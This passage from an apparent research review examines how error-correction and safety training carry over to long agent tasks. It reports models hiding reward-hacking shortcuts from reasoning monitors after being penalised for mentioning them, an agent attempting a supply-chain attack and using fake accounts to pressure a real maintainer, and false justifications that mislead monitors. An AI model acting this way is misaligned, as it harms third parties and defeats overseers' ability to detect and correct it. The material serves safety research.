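These detectors kept much of their skill on natural errors, while Wu and colleagues' self-correctors mostly lost theirs. One reason may be that models treat their own text differently from text written by others. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The simplest error was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3.

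Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error, but only 28% when the same error is in its own answer, has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%. Since the error was identical in both places, these models often failed to correct errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message.

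A verifier avoids this problem because it always receives the output as someone else's. Self-correctors can also overcome it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Training one Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which included self-corrections, reduced it by 76%. The improvement appeared on mathematical tests even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot to begin with.

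These improvements sound more promising than Wu and colleagues' results, but they all concern errors that somebody inserted into the model's answer. They do not show that the models became better at noticing their own mistakes.

Tsui also tested natural errors by showing models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. A copy of the acting model is therefore a poor verifier. Even though it judges from outside, it tends to accept the same wrong answers. If the database agent misreads how far back the records go, its copy will probably accept the wrong date.

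This complicates the comparison between verifiers and self-correctors. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT's code, but the detectors for scientific reviews looked for errors made by people, and the image detector was a separate network. Wu and colleagues' models faced errors from a near copy of themselves. The verifiers may have done better because they judged from outside, because most of the errors came from a different source, or because the larger ones were more capable. To separate these explanations, researchers could train several models on the same inserted errors and have each one check its own outputs and the others'.

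Outside information can also help a model correct itself. King and Koutavas's model improved greatly after training on spoiled loop invariants, but it received the proof checker's error message with each one. It therefore did not have to detect that something was wrong, which Wu and colleagues' models usually failed to do when the error was their own.

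## From safe single steps to safe multi-step behaviour

Suppose training does make a model's own errors rarer at each step. How much safer a long task becomes then depends on how the errors are related. In the simplest case, the model makes an error with the same probability $e$ at every step, whatever happened earlier, and the probability of completing $H$ steps without an error is

$$(1-e)^H$$

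For a task of 100 steps, this gives:

| Error rate per step | No errors | One error | Two or more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 37.0% | 26.4% |
| 0.5% | 60.6% | 30.4% | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 9.1% | 0.5% |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of flawless runs from 37% to 90% and makes runs with at least two errors 57 times rarer. Halving the 1% rate removes about two thirds of the runs with at least two errors. These improvements don't depend on the coupling effect.

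*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless run drops to some level $s$. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, the limit is about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times as long.

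The formula overstates the benefit of single-step training in two ways. First, it assumes that training helps equally at every step. If the database agent misjudges one particular step in 20% of runs and training doesn't improve that step, at most 80% of runs can be flawless, however good the other 99 steps become. Second, the formula counts only errors in individual steps. Even if $e$ were zero, the agent could still sometimes lose the old records by saving the backup in the temporary folder and then emptying that folder.

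### When errors lead to more errors

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a simple task that required no planning or factual knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs.

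Accuracy could have fallen simply because the conversation got longer. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models became less accurate as the share of errors increased. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so size largely solved the problem of length, but not the problem of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a language model tends to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which may be another wrong answer after a series of wrong answers.

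By contrast, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations, or because the setup removed the models' earlier reasoning from the history. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't reason, but prompting models to recheck their earlier answers did not reliably help.

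This is encouraging evidence about whether errors cause further errors, but it doesn't mean the reasoning models recovered from their mistakes. The accuracy measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Similarly, in the database job, an agent could accept a truncated backup and then carry out every remaining step correctly, including the deletion.

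A small calculation shows why the dependence matters for training. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of steps until its first mistake and in 5% of steps after it. The table gives the share of 100-step runs with two or more errors.

| How errors arise and what training changes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | 26.4% | 0.5% |
| More errors after the first, both rates cut tenfold | 54.4% | 2.0% |
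| More errors after the first, only the rate of first errors cut tenfold | 54.4% | 7.7% |

The last row is the closest to training with edited negatives, because the text before an inserted error is correct. In that row, runs with several errors become seven times rarer, which is useful but far less than 57 times.

The frequency of this effect in real agents is less certain. Sinha and colleagues read published notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled the effect. In one case, an agent on a shopping site kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They warn that whether a step is correct in such tasks is often a matter of opinion.

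### Training at the step where a task goes wrong

If a failure starts with one step and spreads, developers can look for that step in the model's own runs and train the model at that point. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for search agents, which answer a question by running several web-style searches and combining the results. As in the temporary folder case, the harm may not be visible in any single step, because the agent can split a harmful request into queries that each look harmless and then assemble a harmful answer.

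Their method builds a tree of possible runs for each harmful request, using a stronger model to estimate which branches are heading for a harmful answer. In every run that ends in one, the method picks out the earliest risky step, later risky steps and the final answer. At each of these points, the model being trained writes a safer alternative to what it did. The method then pairs the original and the alternative, which share the same history, and trains the model on these preference pairs with a version of DPO.

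Unlike edited negatives, these pairs can have a shared history that already contains a risky step, so the model also learns what to do after it has started to go wrong. A pair like this would teach the database agent not to delete "surplus" records after accepting a bad backup.

Shen and colleagues trained two models and compared them with several alternatives. The figures are the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

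| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 45.9% | 19.1% |
| Search agent, no further training | 52.1% | 27.3% |
| Search agent with a filter on each query | 43.5% | 20.5% |
| Search-R1, rewarded for correct answers only | 57.8% | 43.9% |
| Safesearch, rewarded for safe answers and safe queries too | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| COMPASS, trained on pairs from risky steps | 18.0% | 14.6% |

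COMPASS produced the fewest harmful answers on both models. It also did better than a variant trained only on pairs of final answers. Another variant, which imitated the good examples without training on any bad ones, gave few harmful answers but became worse at ordinary questions.

The filter is a verifier that judges one step at a time. Shen and colleagues conclude that it gives only partial protection, since the filtered agents still gave harmful answers in 32% of cases on average. But the models without search did so about as often, at 32.5% on average. The filter removed all of the harm that searching added for Qwen, and 6.8 of the 8.2 points it added for Llama. A query filter cannot prevent most of the remaining harm, because the model can write a harmful answer from its own knowledge. These figures are therefore weak evidence that a verifier of single steps misses harmful combinations.

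Part of COMPASS's advantage may also come from its agent taking fewer steps, which leaves fewer opportunities for harm. On the three sets of requests, it took 2.6 to 3.5 steps on average, against 4.7 to 5.2 for the untrained agent. Shorter runs can't be the whole explanation, because the trained agent also gave safer answers when the researchers compared only runs without searches, or only runs with harmful searches.

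COMPASS doesn't fully test the argument about edited negatives, because it tested the models on new requests but familiar kinds of failure. The training runs already included harmful answers assembled from innocent-looking queries, and no test held back one kind of combination to see whether training on its parts would prevent it. The study shows that training on the individual steps of compound failures can make such failures rarer, but not that a developer can leave out the compound failures and train on single errors alone.

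Methods of this sort also need enough failures to train on. In *First-Unsafe-Step Counterfactual DPO for KPI-Gaming in Autonomous LLM Agents*, Uyar got only 36 unsafe steps from 384 runs of a small model. Training on them brought no improvement, though the test was too small to be conclusive. Edited negatives have an advantage here because a developer can insert an error that the model almost never makes.

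### Rewarding the whole trajectory

Reinforcement learning can work without finding the bad step. The model carries out the whole task, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat runs with high scores. In principle, this also works for changes that are harmful only in combination.

If the agent in the database job saves the backup in the temporary folder with probability $p$ and independently empties that folder at the end with probability $q$, the old records survive in a fraction $1-pq$ of runs. When both probabilities are 10%, that is 99%. Lowering $p$ to 9% raises it to 99.1%, so rewarding the agent when the records survive discourages it from using the folder, even though that choice is harmless in most runs.

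The incentive is weak, however. If using the folder always destroyed the records, lowering $p$ by one percentage point would prevent losses in a full 1% of runs, ten times as many. The incentive also fades as training works. Once the agent empties the folder in only 1% of runs, the pressure against saving there is a hundred times weaker than it would be for an outright error. With both probabilities at 1%, a developer would see only one loss in 10,000 runs. Reinforcement learning may therefore make the combination uncommon without removing either behaviour.

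The comparison by Shen and colleagues does not show that whole-trajectory rewards are worse than training on single steps. Safesearch, which mainly rewards final answers, came within two points of COMPASS on Qwen but was ten points worse on Llama. The two methods also used different data, and Safesearch needed about nine times as many training questions. The result for Search-R1 is clearer, since rewarding only correct answers made both agents more harmful.

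It is also possible to train on a model's own outputs while still giving a signal at every token. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use two copies of a model. One copy, the student, answers a prompt $\tilde{x}$ that contains something misleading, such as a user insisting on a wrong answer. The other, the teacher, stays frozen and sees the same prompt without the misleading part, $x$. For each token $y_t$ that the student writes, training tends to reduce the difference

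$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t|y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t|y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ come from the student itself, so if it has already gone wrong, the teacher's probabilities still indicate what to write next. An edited negative gives no such guidance.

Training on a model's own outputs reduced the share of answers that gave in to the user from 15.4% to 8.1% across three models. Ordinary training on answers collected in advance reduced it only to 11.2%, and in one case lowered a model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points. The result supports training on a model's own outputs, but it isn't direct evidence about compound failures because each test was a single question.

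### A penalty on visible shortcuts

Rewards for whole trajectories have their own weakness, because they act on what the developer can measure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analyzed a training run in which the training signal acted on the model's written reasoning and in effect penalized the model for openly mentioning shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

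Over the course of training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would then have risen from 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop therefore misrepresents how much the behaviour changed, because it measures vocabulary rather than shortcuts. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

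If a monitor reads a model's reasoning, taking a shortcut and not mentioning it is a compound failure, because the omission hides the shortcut. The penalty on openly mentioned shortcuts made open mention rarer, but unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. A model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the penalty itself does not favour giving it up.

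A poorly chosen preference pair could have the same effect. If the bad output takes a shortcut and admits it, while the good output does neither, training makes both the shortcut and the admission less likely. A developer could help prevent this by adding pairs that differ only by a small edit, where both outputs take the same shortcut but only the better one admits it afterwards. The shared shortcut cancels out of DPO's loss, so the pair rewards only the admission. It is unknown whether this would work in practice, because shared weights could still make the shortcut more likely.

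### Right when asked, wrong during the task

Developers who train a model on edited negatives hope that once it has learned to tell a bad action from a good one, it will also avoid the bad action in a long task. An incident in July 2026 gives reason to doubt this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could find protected data in a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test allowed internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

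In the worst run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real project, then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Each step was plainly wrong on its own, unlike the steps in the temporary folder case. If safe judgement about single actions carried over to long tasks, the model should have stopped at the start.

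*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined what the model would say about its own conduct. Agents on long tasks often replace the record of their earlier work with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the test. They either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

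After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, which reduced the attacks to three of 25 runs.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause real harm. The size of the gap depends somewhat on the question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, including Mythos 5.

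This incident is close to a direct counterexample to the comparison between a training pair and a test. The model recognizes the harmful action, which corresponds to a test killing a mutant, but still takes that action while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not check this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. We also can't tell from the incident whether that training used edited negatives.

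Another possibility is that the history affected the model as it did in the running-total experiment. The added facts corrected what the summary said about the maintainer, but the model was still continuing a task in which it had already prepared an attack. The direct questions did not require it to take the next step of that plan. If this is right, developers would need preference pairs that begin in the middle of a bad plan, as some of COMPASS's pairs do. However, Mythos 5 reasons before it acts, and reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors when the task was only adding numbers.

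The gap is more encouraging for verifiers. If a model gives the right answer to a separate question, a developer can ask that question before each important action and block the action if the answer is no. This works only if the verifier has the right information. When the summary had few additions, Mythos 5 often said that the maintainer was a simulated character and gave poor arguments for this. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files. A verifier that received only the same summary could easily have made the same mistake.

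A false justification can also hide a harmful action from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the reasoning made it look acceptable. The false justification and the harmful action are not independent errors in such cases, since a model disposed to continue will tend to produce a justification when the action requires one. They resemble the two wrong dates that come from a single misreading, which always match.

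Many of the attacks came with no such justification. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The ability to judge whether an action would cause such harm doesn't help if the model never considers harm during the task.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on complex tasks. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replay of the incident, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that its alignment might be under test, which may explain part of the improvement. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI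 models.
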